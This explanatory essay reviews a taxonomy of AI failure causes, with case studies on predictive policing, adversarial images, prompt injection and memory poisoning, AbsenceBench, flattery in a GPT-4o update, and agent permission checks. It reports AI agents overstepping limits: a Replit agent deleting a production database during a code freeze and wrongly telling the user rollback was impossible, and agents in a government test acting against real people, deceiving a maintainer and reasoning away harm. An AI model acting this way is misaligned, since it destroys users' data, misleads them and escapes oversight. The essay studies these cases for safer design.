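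Real deployments may not behave like the urn. The loop is strongest for offences that the police discover themselves. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) calls arrests a poor measure of offending, particularly for offences that come to light only through stop and search. But most programs that predict the location of crime rely on offences reported by the public, such as burglary, according to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018).

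Brantingham and colleagues analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received a daily map of 20 target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source randomised each day. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the target areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

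This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a feedback loop. A loop builds up in the crime records over months, and the trial alternated between the algorithm and the analyst by day within the same months and districts. The authors acknowledge that the comparison also does not show whether both maps led to biased arrests, and they expect worse results from programs that use arrests as input. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* adds that a favourable 2015 paper, which included field trials with the Los Angeles police, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

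Crime reports are a biased source of data because people in some neighbourhoods call the police less often. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime received fewer predictions, whatever their actual crime rate. Their own simulation covered 300 days in Baltimore and compared predictive programs with hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive programs were fairer and more accurate over the period, but their bias grew faster. In some runs, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods.

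The Baltimore result qualifies Chanda and Banerjee's statement that PredPol keeps sending officers to minority areas. A feedback loop amplifies any imbalance in the records, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and the offence. PredPol may also predict crime poorly. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found fewer than 100 matches.

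### Planted input

Although Chanda and Banerjee exclude misuse, their input cases include several deliberate tricks. Bkav, a Vietnamese security firm, unlocked an iPhone X with a 3D-printed mask, even though Apple had trained Face ID on masks made with the help of Hollywood specialists. Someone else used glasses and tape to defeat the phone's check for a live face. Chanda and Banerjee also mention T-shirts with printed patterns that cause object-recognition software to miss the wearer or detect something else. They classify the shirts as CI3, the same category as the squirrel and dragonfly cases.

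Language models have a similar weakness. When a model summarises an email or a web page, the user's request and the document reach it as one stream of text. If the document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite demonstrations of two related attacks. An attacker can place text in a collection that the system searches, or can use ordinary queries to get false notes into an agent's memory, where they influence its later actions. As in CI4, the underlying flaw is that the system fails to separate commands from its other input.

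There is a good case for including hostile inputs in the table. A speaker that reliably ignores conversations about flooring is also harder to trick, and investigators may not know at first whether someone caused a failure on purpose. Pan and colleagues take this view, and say a system's makers should specify how it will perform under hostile conditions, among others. Yu and colleagues instead classify hostile inputs as external attacks, separate from data faults.

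The argument for treating attacks separately from accidental errors is that calculations such as (1 − p)^N assume that situations arise by chance. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure and can then use it against every copy of the system. A pattern that would appear by chance once in a billion pictures can appear whenever someone wears a shirt printed with it. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore no evidence that a system can withstand an attack. Incident reports cannot provide the failure rate under attack either because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they rarely record how much the system was used.

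Codes CI3 and CI4 can describe the weakness an attacker exploited. The table has no place for the attacker's actions, just as it has none for those of the truck driver in Las Vegas, so an investigator would have to record the attacker's access and purpose separately.

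## Processing errors: ignored information, wrong logic and harmful updates

Eight of the 28 causes arise at the processing stage, four as omissions (OP1–OP4) and four as commissions (CP1–CP4). They apply only if the input was adequate. For OP1, Chanda and Banerjee judge this by whether a person could have drawn the right conclusion from the input. This test is weak because a person also brings knowledge that the system never received. A stronger test is to give the same system the same input and change only the request. If the system then answers correctly, the input contained the necessary information and the system could use it.

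### Important information left unused

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, applied this test to 64 short radiology cases built from templates. Each case described a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and an unrelated danger, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Shin gave four language models each case with three different instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, and to address only the nodule.

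Shin scored each answer 1 if it mentioned the danger and 0 otherwise. The gap for a case is the score under the open instruction minus the score under the narrow one. Shin counted only cases where the model mentioned the danger under the open instruction, so that failing to recognise a danger is not mistaken for ignoring it.

The models reported the danger in about 100% of cases when given the open instruction. When they were asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the danger.

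One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that people overlook things for the same reason, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had pasted into it. This is a good reply for the work-up request, because a doctor who asks about a nodule presumably still wants to hear about a collapsed lung. It is less convincing for the third instruction, because a system that stays silent when the user demands silence has not clearly failed by Chanda and Banerjee's definition.

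The exact percentages depend on artificial cases and on language models as graders. The effect ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, and one flagship model reliably reported dangers even when the request was narrow. In a test with 24 scenarios, a separate process reviewed each case with an open question and restored every omitted finding. This remedy adds a step without changing the input, as the repair test requires for OP1.

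### Noticing what is missing from a text

In a special case of OP1, the important information is an absence, such as a clause that has disappeared from a contract. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The models received both versions, so their input was complete.

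The score is the F1 score, which penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of missing lines the model found, FP the number of lines it listed by mistake, and FN the number of missing lines it overlooked. Suppose a 100-line poem has lost 10 lines, and a model lists 12 lines, of which 8 are correct. The model's score is 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or 73%. A model that copied out the whole poem would find all 10 missing lines but score only 18%, because it would also list 90 lines that were not missing.

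| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

"Thinking" means that the model wrote out intermediate reasoning before it answered.

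Models find added text much more easily than deleted text. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and code changes at the same rate, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The same models scored between 29.0% and 73.5% when looking for lines deleted from poems and code changes.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one part of a text to another. At each position, the model computes a query q and compares it with the key kᵢ of every position i it can read. Leaving aside a scaling factor, position i receives the weight exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), and the model draws more information from positions with larger weights. Because a deleted line has no position in the copy, it has no key there, and the model cannot assign any weight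 to the gap.

To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier. A model given the location of each gap only has to look up what the original contains there.

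The project's leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has models from the original paper in the top four places, but other researchers have published newer results. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a re-run with a Claude model, in which two pipelines generated the test code from the AbsenceBench paper. Both runs scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes, one scored 23.4% and the other 44.7%. The poem and number tests therefore look nearly solved for that model. The code result is hard to interpret because rewriting the test software alone changed the score by 21 points.

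Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, used the task to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on damaged text. They inserted spaces inside words, as happens when software scans a printed page badly. Scores fell at moderate levels of damage but partly recovered when spaces separated all the letters. The researchers think the models process normal text as words and fully separated text as letters, and that neither method works well for text in between. All three models scored close to the maximum at finding insertions in code, but scores for finding deletions were far below it.

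This weakness matters when one model has to check another's work. Some doctors use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, called a judge, then often compares the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single error. The error was a deleted fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered one in 202. A judge is right about a pair if it scores the flawed note lower, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight versions of the judge were right about 79–94% of the additions and alterations but only 50–63% of the deletions.

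In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. In this setting, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times did not produce a usable detector. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note. One version of this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

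The procedure replaces the search for gaps with checks on stated facts, which makes this a clear example of OP1. The transcript always contained the missing fact, and an extra step was enough for the system to use it more often. Most omissions still went undetected. Fox and colleagues also ran the eight original judges without a reasoning step, to match typical budgets, so a judge that reasons first might do better. They cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. If that result carries over to clinical notes, human reviewers also miss a lot, but they catch omissions about as often as factual errors.

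### Ambiguity, errors and time limits

OP2 covers input with more than one meaning. Shortly after Apple released its voice assistant Siri in 2011, a user said "Siri, call me an ambulance", and Siri replied that it would address the user as "an ambulance" from then on. Both readings are grammatical, but mistaking a request for an ambulance for a request to change a name is far more harmful than the reverse.

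When a user says "Call me an ambulance", an assistant could read it as a request for help or for a nickname. Asking which they meant is worthwhile whenever the probability of an emergency, multiplied by the harm of ignoring one, exceeds the nuisance of an unnecessary question. If ignoring an emergency is 10,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 10,000. Even if the nickname is the likelier meaning, acting on it without asking can therefore be a mistake.

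When one processing step resolves an ambiguity wrongly, the mistake can become an input error for the next step. Chanda and Banerjee retell an old story about a computer that translated "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, producing "The Vodka is good but the meat is rotten". The first translation chose the wrong senses of "spirit" and "flesh". The second may have been accurate, but the text it started from had already lost the intended meaning.

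The example for OP3, failing to stop after an error, is the humanoid robot Sophia. At a public demonstration in 2016, its creator asked Sophia whether it wanted to destroy humans and added, "Please say 'no.'" Sophia answered, "OK. I will destroy humans." The code fits this case poorly because nothing suggests that the software had detected an error that should have stopped it. Chanda and Banerjee explain that Sophia mistook a question for a command. That is an ambiguity, which belongs under OP2.

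Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries, skipped validation and failures to stop among the ways an agent's working loop can break down. Suppose an agent orders a spare part, receives no confirmation because the shop's website is slow, and tries again every minute. If the shop accepts every order, the agent will have ordered 60 parts after an hour. Each attempt was reasonable on its own, but the program had no rule for when to give up.

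Pan and colleagues want developers to count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or consults a person. Many tests award points only for correct answers, so a model that guesses with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than one that declines to answer. A developer who optimises for the score may therefore be training the model to commit OP3 errors.

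Chanda and Banerjee's main example of OP4, insufficient or slow processing, is the fatal Uber crash. They explain that a system that runs out of time can either refrain from acting, in which case a person has to take over, or carry on without having fully processed the situation. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it travels another 7 metres during an extra half second of computing. Developers can save time by having the software classify more objects as harmless, but it may then ignore a pedestrian. If it treats every object as a hazard, the car brakes constantly. Chanda and Banerjee cite reports that an unusual number of self-driving cars have been hit from behind.

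For language models, the limit is usually the amount of text they may generate before answering, and raising it does not always help. In Fu and colleagues' tests, thinking improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.9%. It used about 8,000 extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), while the documents and instructions together averaged only 5,000. Tong and colleagues found that thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 but sometimes made Gemini 3.0 Flash worse. An analyst who suspects OP4 should therefore repeat the task with a higher limit. If the answer does not improve, lack of time was probably not the cause.

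### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer instead of on what makes the answer right. Shortcut learning probably explains Chanda and Banerjee's example of CP1, an error in which the logic concentrates on an unimportant part of the input. The Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle installed a camera to follow the ball automatically, but during home games it repeatedly followed the referee's bald head, especially when players or shadows obscured the ball.

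Models learn shortcuts because training rewards whatever reduces errors. Suppose the brightest round object is the ball in 9,900 of 10,000 training pictures. A model that always picks the brightest round object is right 99% of the time, and learning more about balls could improve its answers in only the other 100 pictures. It will also score about 99% on test pictures from the same footage, so the developers have no reason to suspect a problem. But if a bald referee is in view for 80% of a match, and players hide the ball during a quarter of that time, the model will follow his head for 20% of the match.

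The grass that led a neural network to see sheep on empty hillsides is also a shortcut, although Chanda and Banerjee classify it as irrelevant input (CI3). Grass has nothing to do with being a sheep, but roundness is a property of a ball, so the camera's developers could not simply have removed roundness as a cue. They could have made the model use movement as well, since a kicked ball travels much faster than a referee's head. The video already shows movement, so this repair would change only the logic, which supports the code CP1. But they could also have added training footage with bald referees, which would make the error an input omission (OI2).

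Pan and colleagues list shortcut learning among model failures. They also argue that a generative system has failed if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. This standard is stricter than counting correct answers, and it suits shortcuts, which give correct answers only while the coincidence they rely on holds. To find a shortcut, testers have to create a case where the coincidence doesn't hold, for example by filming a bald man on a pitch without a ball.

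### The panda and the gibbon

Chanda and Banerjee's example for OP1 is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled a gibbon after somebody had overlaid a faint pattern on it. They describe the pattern as a random tie-dye design or a burst of TV static. This is a mistake, because the pattern comes from a calculation on the classifier itself. The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the example in 2014 with the following formula:

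x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In the formula, x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the numbers inside the model. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The sign function reduces this to +1 if the loss rises, −1 if it falls, and 0 if it does not change. Nearly every pixel value therefore moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

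A simplified classifier shows why this is so effective. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A total of +3 corresponds to a 95% probability of "panda", and −3 to 5%. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.004, which is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The formula lowers values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change reduces the total by 0.00004, so all 150,528 together reduce it by about 6. If the total was +3, it is now −3, and the probability of "panda" has fallen from 95% to 5% with no visible change to any pixel.

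Random static of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of its changes raise the total and half lower it. The typical net change is √150,528 × 0.00004, or about 0.016, which leaves the probability of "panda" at 95%. The calculated pattern changes the total almost 400 times as much. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but many behave similarly under such small changes.

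The correction matters for testing because a developer who believes that the pattern is random might add static to thousands of pictures, see no errors and conclude that the classifier is safe. It also affects how the error is coded. Chanda and Banerjee chose OP1 because the classifier did not adequately process the part of the picture that matters, but the classifier also gave decisive weight to differences that no person would notice, which is CP1.

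Somebody also had to plant the pattern, and the formula requires access to the model's internal numbers. Yu and colleagues call an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the inputs and the resulting labels or confidence scores. Keeping a model secret therefore prevents attackers from using the formula directly, but it doesn't prevent every attack.

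### Unsuitable and misplaced logic

Chanda and Banerjee illustrate CP2, unsuitable logic, with Amazon's Rekognition, but AbsenceBench provides a clearer example. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve its tasks in time proportional to the length of the text, so a language model is the wrong tool for finding deleted lines. However, the failure counts as CP2 only if the repair replaces the model with the simple program. If the repair keeps the model and adds a step that checks each line, the failure is OP1. Clinical notes allow fewer repairs, because a scribe rephrases what people said and a line-by-line comparison would report almost everything as missing.

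CP4 means that logic needed in one part of a system runs in another part that does not need it. Some Google Home Mini speakers switched themselves on, recorded thousands of minutes of their owners' conversations and sent the recordings to Google. Chanda and Banerjee suggest that a legitimate listening function was active in the wrong place, or that developers had accidentally left a testing feature on. Both explanations are guesses. Chanda and Banerjee also mention that one speaker had tried to listen to the television, which points to a faulty trigger. If the speakers registered requests that nobody had made, the error occurred at the input stage and the recording logic worked as intended.

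### Updates that break a working system

CP3 covers ill-conceived updates and features. Alex Harker took three photographs of friends at a Canadian ski resort, and Google Photos offered to merge them into a panorama. In the result, one friend's head and shoulders towered over the mountains. Chanda and Banerjee recommend testing such features on millions of pictures, but what the developers check matters more than the number of pictures, because a test that looked only for visible seams between the photographs could have missed this error.

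OpenAI faced a more serious case in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users. Ordinary tests easily miss flattery because a flattering answer can be fluent and factually correct, and users may rate it highly. An update can therefore improve every measured score while making the model worse. The harmful change is an error of commission. If nobody measured flattery before the release, that was also an error of omission, and measuring it might have kept the change from reaching the public.

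In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded the answers of its Claude models. Such bugs affect the systems that run a model rather than the model itself. Testing a model before release cannot reveal a fault introduced into the servers later, so developers need to keep testing the live service. As with data leakage, the table has no code for the missing check, so an analyst would record CP3 in both cases and note the omission separately.

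Fox and colleagues found that a small change to an AI judge's instructions can look like an improvement if it is tested only on texts with errors. They used 300 medical texts, 156 with an error labelled by physicians and 144 without one. None of the errors was an omission. One version of the judge checked only accuracy, and the other also checked completeness. The second version caught 151 of the 156 errors, compared with 137 for the first, but it also wrongly flagged 105 of the 144 correct texts, compared with 76. Its ability to tell the two kinds of text apart had barely changed, and it mainly flagged more texts of both kinds.

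Pan and colleagues conclude from such problems that test results are evidence only for the exact configuration that produced them, so developers should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and repeat the tests it could affect. Some changes come from outside, however. Yu and colleagues list changes to application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which programs use one another's services, as a cause of failure. A company that updates its API can break its customers' systems, and the customers can repeat their tests only if they know about the change.

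## Output errors: missing actions and wrong actions

Nine of the 28 causes arise at the output stage, four as omissions (OO1–OO4) and five as commissions (CO1–CO5). They apply when a system receives adequate input and processes it correctly, but lacks the right action or takes a wrong one. Several of Chanda and Banerjee's examples do not meet this condition, because an input or processing fault explains them at least as well. AI agents, which can delete files and send messages without a person's approval, provide clearer examples.

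### Actions that nobody provided

OO1 covers actions that are beyond current technology. For example, warehouse robots could not pick goods as varied as shampoo, hammers and milk out of bins as well as people can, and a robotic janitor cannot make a room smell right because it cannot smell. These cases fit Ackoff's definition of omission poorly, since nobody neglected something they could have done. If there was a mistake, it was giving a robot a job that requires such an action. The janitor's problem also starts with a missing sensor, which would make it an OI3 error.

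OO2 applies when a change in the surroundings calls for a new kind of action. Traffic police in major Chinese cities use face-recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and display their names and faces on public screens. In November 2018, the police admitted that they had wrongly shamed a businesswoman after a camera recognised her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. A researcher at CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, suggested that the algorithm lacked liveness detection, a check that a face belongs to a live person.

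The example does not fit OO2 well. Buses presumably carried advertisements before the cameras arrived, and liveness detection changes what the system concludes from a picture, not what it can do. Under the order rule, a face on the side of a bus is a missing variant of a familiar situation (OI2). As an output repair, the system could send each picture to an officer and publish it only with the officer's approval. This repair would come under OO4 and would also catch mistakes unrelated to advertisements.

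### Messages that do not arrive

With OO3, the system chooses the right action, but it does not reach the right recipient in time. Chanda and Banerjee compare this to an email stuck in the outbox, or a cancelled print job that prints days later. They expect such failures to be worse when no person is involved in sending the message, because the recipient may mistake silence for a decision. If an AI system's payment to a local authority gets stuck, the authority may conclude that the company refuses to pay and take harsh measures.

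Business software often prevents this with certified messaging. System A sends a task to system B and expects an acknowledgement. If none arrives in time, A requests it again. B then confirms that it has the task or replies that it never received it. If B never received the task, A resends it if it is still relevant. A checks before resending because the acknowledgement may have been lost rather than the task, and resending could then create a duplicate order, as with the 60 spare parts.

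Suppose a network loses one message in 100 at random. Without acknowledgements, 1% of tasks disappear and nobody notices. If the sender tries up to three times to get an acknowledgement, all three messages are lost for only one task in a million. This figure assumes that the losses are independent, whereas an outage would stop all three attempts. Even then, the sender could detect that the receiver had not answered and raise the alarm some other way.

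Chanda and Banerjee think certified messaging suits people badly. People seldom acknowledge routine messages and save their attention for exceptions, so they would find it tiresome to confirm every action and to expect confirmation of their own. Chanda and Banerjee conclude that nobody should deploy an AI system that exchanges messages with a person and needs an acknowledgement at every step.

People can routinely acknowledge messages if they have training and a good reason, as pilots do when they read instructions back to air traffic controllers. A system can also require acknowledgement only when it matters. At the level crossing, the signaller could press a button whenever the alarm rings, and the alarm could ring in a second signal box if nobody presses the button within five seconds. Pressing it would only show that somebody had heard the alarm, not that they had stopped the train.

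### The Henn-na Hotel robots

The Henn-na Hotel opened in Japan in 2015 with robots as receptionists, cleaners, porters and room assistants. Guests soon complained. The robots often broke down and could not answer questions satisfactorily. The room assistants also mistook snoring for a wake command and startled guests at night.

Chanda and Banerjee code this as OO4, the lack of a relevant way to decide what to do. A hotel employee who cannot solve a problem asks a colleague or manager, who may know more. If a guest wants a different room, the answer depends on other bookings, when rooms become free and how long a repair will take. If no room is available, someone must decide whether to offer compensation or a transfer to another hotel. The robots had separate roles, and Chanda and Banerjee found no description of how the robots handled requests that involved several roles or needed wider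 information.

They recommend that a company define in advance when an AI system should act, when it should hand over to a person, and how to break a deadlock between the two. This would help with a room change, which a robot can recognise as a request it cannot answer. It would not have stopped the room assistants from waking guests, because an assistant that mistakes snoring for a command detects no reason to hand over. Under the order rule, that failure would be classed as CI4, noise taken for a command. Access to a manager helps only if the system can detect that it needs one or somebody else forces it to stop and ask.

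### Four misheard steps

The recording of the couple in Portland is the example for CO1, bad interaction between modules of the same system. The couple learned of it when one of the husband's employees phoned from Seattle and told them to unplug their devices. Amazon explained that the Echo had misheard background conversation four times. It first heard a word that sounded like "Alexa" and woke up, then heard a request to send a message. When it asked aloud who the message was for, it matched the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether the name was correct and heard "right".

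Amazon called this chain of events unlikely, and Chanda and Banerjee consider the explanation weak partly because it depends on so many mistakes. But an unlikely chain will occur somewhere if enough devices are listening. The table below uses invented probabilities, starting with speakers that wake by mistake about once every 12 days.

| Step | Assumed probability | Cases per day among ten million speakers |
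|---|---|---|
| The speaker wakes by mistake | 0.0864 per speaker per day | 864,000 |
| It hears "send message" | 1 in 1,000 | 864 |
| It matches speech to a contact | 1 in 100 | 8.6 |
| It hears "right" | 1 in 10 | 0.86 |

The owner of a single speaker would wait about 32,000 years on average for it to send such a recording, but ten million speakers would send about 315 a year. Newspapers report only on the household where it happened. The length of the chain is therefore little evidence against Amazon's account.

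Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps before it because the steps are related. A speaker that has mistaken a conversation for a command is still listening to that conversation when it asks its next question. People who have not noticed the speaker keep talking, which gives it more speech to misinterpret. The answers to both of its questions came through the same microphone that had caused the first mistake. If the owner had to confirm new messages by tapping a phone, and this reduced mistaken confirmations from one in ten to one in 10,000, the number of unintended messages would fall from 315 a year to about one every three years.

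If Amazon's account is true, the order rule again leads to CI4, and the analyst never reaches CO1. Chanda and Banerjee instead suspect unresolved inconsistencies between the Echo's modules. They speculate that the Echo linked the talk about floors with deliveries, which the husband may have discussed with his employee. They offer no evidence for this explanation, which is more elaborate than mishearing.

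### Bad interaction with surroundings and other technology

CO2 covers failures in which a system interacts badly with its physical surroundings. In 2017, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas tripped over a curtain and fell off a stage at the end of a demonstration. Chanda and Banerjee speculate that the performance had worn out some of its components, although failing to detect the curtain would explain the fall just as well. They suggest training robots in rooms where people push them, the lights go out and the floor is slippery. They also suggest that a robot that detects an internal fault it cannot repair should move to the nearest safe place and wait, but admit that robots might then withdraw too often to be of much use.

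An example of CO3, which concerns other technology, is Twitter's automatic cropping of large pictures. The programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded collages with the faces of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell in various positions, and the preview showed McConnell in each case. Changing the colour of the men's ties made no difference, but the preview showed Obama when Arcieri inverted the picture's colours.

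Arcieri's test shows how a few changes to the input can narrow down a cause. Changing the picture's colours affected the result but moving the faces did not, so the fault probably lay in how the cropping software weighted parts of an image, which is a processing error. The code CO3 adds little to this explanation. Because the test used a single pair of faces, it cannot show how often the software favoured white people.

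### Behaviour learned from users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016. Users taught it to repeat abuse, and within hours it was posting racist comments. Microsoft took it offline. Its successor, Zo, had safeguards and instructions to avoid politics and religion, but it told a reporter that the Qur'an was "very violent".

Chanda and Banerjee file Tay under CO4, bad interaction with people. It seems to fit CO5 at least as well, since that code covers improper behaviour that a system learns after release. The choice depends on whether Tay only repeated users' words or also learned from them. If it only echoed what a user had just typed, Microsoft could have removed the function that repeats phrases. If it stored what users taught it and later repeated this to others, Microsoft would also have had to filter what it learned from and delete what it had already stored. Both probably happened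 to some extent, but the quoted reports do not distinguish between them.

Google's search suggestions are a clearer example of CO5. They drew on other people's searches, and added "Jewish" to the names of public figures such as the actor Jon Hamm. In Japan, a man won an injunction after the suggestions linked his name to crimes he had not committed. According to a newspaper report that Chanda and Banerjee quote, he had probably lost his job and been turned down by several companies because of the suggestions.

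Some earlier users may have typed a query to send Hamm holiday greetings and others to confirm a prejudice, but the search box cannot distinguish these motives and adds both to the same count. A suggestion can also attract clicks that raise its own rank, which would be a feedback loop (CI5). Occasionally withholding suggestions, as Chanda and Banerjee propose, would give Google some data that its suggestions had not influenced, much as residents' reports do in predictive policing.

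### Replit and the deleted database

The consequences of a wrong output depend on what the system can do. A chatbot can post an offensive sentence, while an agent can delete a company's data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a business network for software founders, was working with an agent from Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Incident 1152, on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, records that the agent reportedly ran destructive commands during the freeze and deleted a live production database.

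The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent may have had some basis for its answer, because a description of the rollback feature quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* includes database changes but refers to the development environment. Deleting the database was an error of commission. If Lemkin had believed the agent and not tried to recover the data, he would have added an error of omission.

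Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the process that led to its action.

Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, so under the order rule the input was adequate and the fault lies in the processing, which gave an important instruction too little weight (OP1). But Replit's main repair was at the output stage. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, an agent working on the development copy cannot delete live data even if it ignores an instruction.

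Pan and colleagues give a formula that helps to compare the two kinds of repair:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

R is the risk, P(violation) is the probability that the agent breaks a rule, and E is the average severity when it does. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database in one session out of 10,000, and that recovering the live database takes 1,000 hours of work while replacing the development copy takes one. Without separation, the risk is 0.1 hours per session. With separation, it falls to 0.0001 hours, even though the agent deletes databases just as often. Replit would have to reduce wrong deletions to one in ten million sessions to get the same risk without separation.

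### Unsanctioned actions in government tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which each agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, across 10 of the runs.

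| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

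The 9 runs out of 43 should not be read as a failure rate for Mythos 5, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Incorrect task instructions also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

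AISI could not say with certainty when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by repeating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour. Because the people in these repeated tests really were simulated, the evidence is the invalid reasoning and the contradiction between the answers and the attacks, rather than the conclusion that the people were simulated.

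### Exceeded authority and missing permission checks

None of the CO codes quite describes an agent that exceeds its authority, because they all involve either a bad interaction or behaviour learned after release. In the Replit case, there was no bad interaction, since the user had given the right instruction and the database carried out a valid command. In AISI's tests, people became involved only because the agent had already decided to target them, so the wrong action caused the interaction.

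OO4 fits the repair better. A system that must get approval before it deletes live data or contacts a stranger has gained a new way of deciding on an action, as the code requires. But Chanda and Banerjee mostly had in mind a system that gets stuck and needs advice, like the hotel robots. Lemkin's agent could have asked him before it deleted anything but did not. AISI's agents would have needed somebody to check their actions even when the agents had no doubts.

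A permission check therefore has to be independent of the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while limiting its access as if it were an untrusted account. A separate program, which the agent cannot switch off, compares every proposed action with what the task allows. It may log a harmless action, ask a person to confirm a risky one, and block a forbidden one. The check works whether the agent has misunderstood the situation or understands it and acts anyway, so it is useful when Järviniemi and colleagues' results leave the motive unclear.

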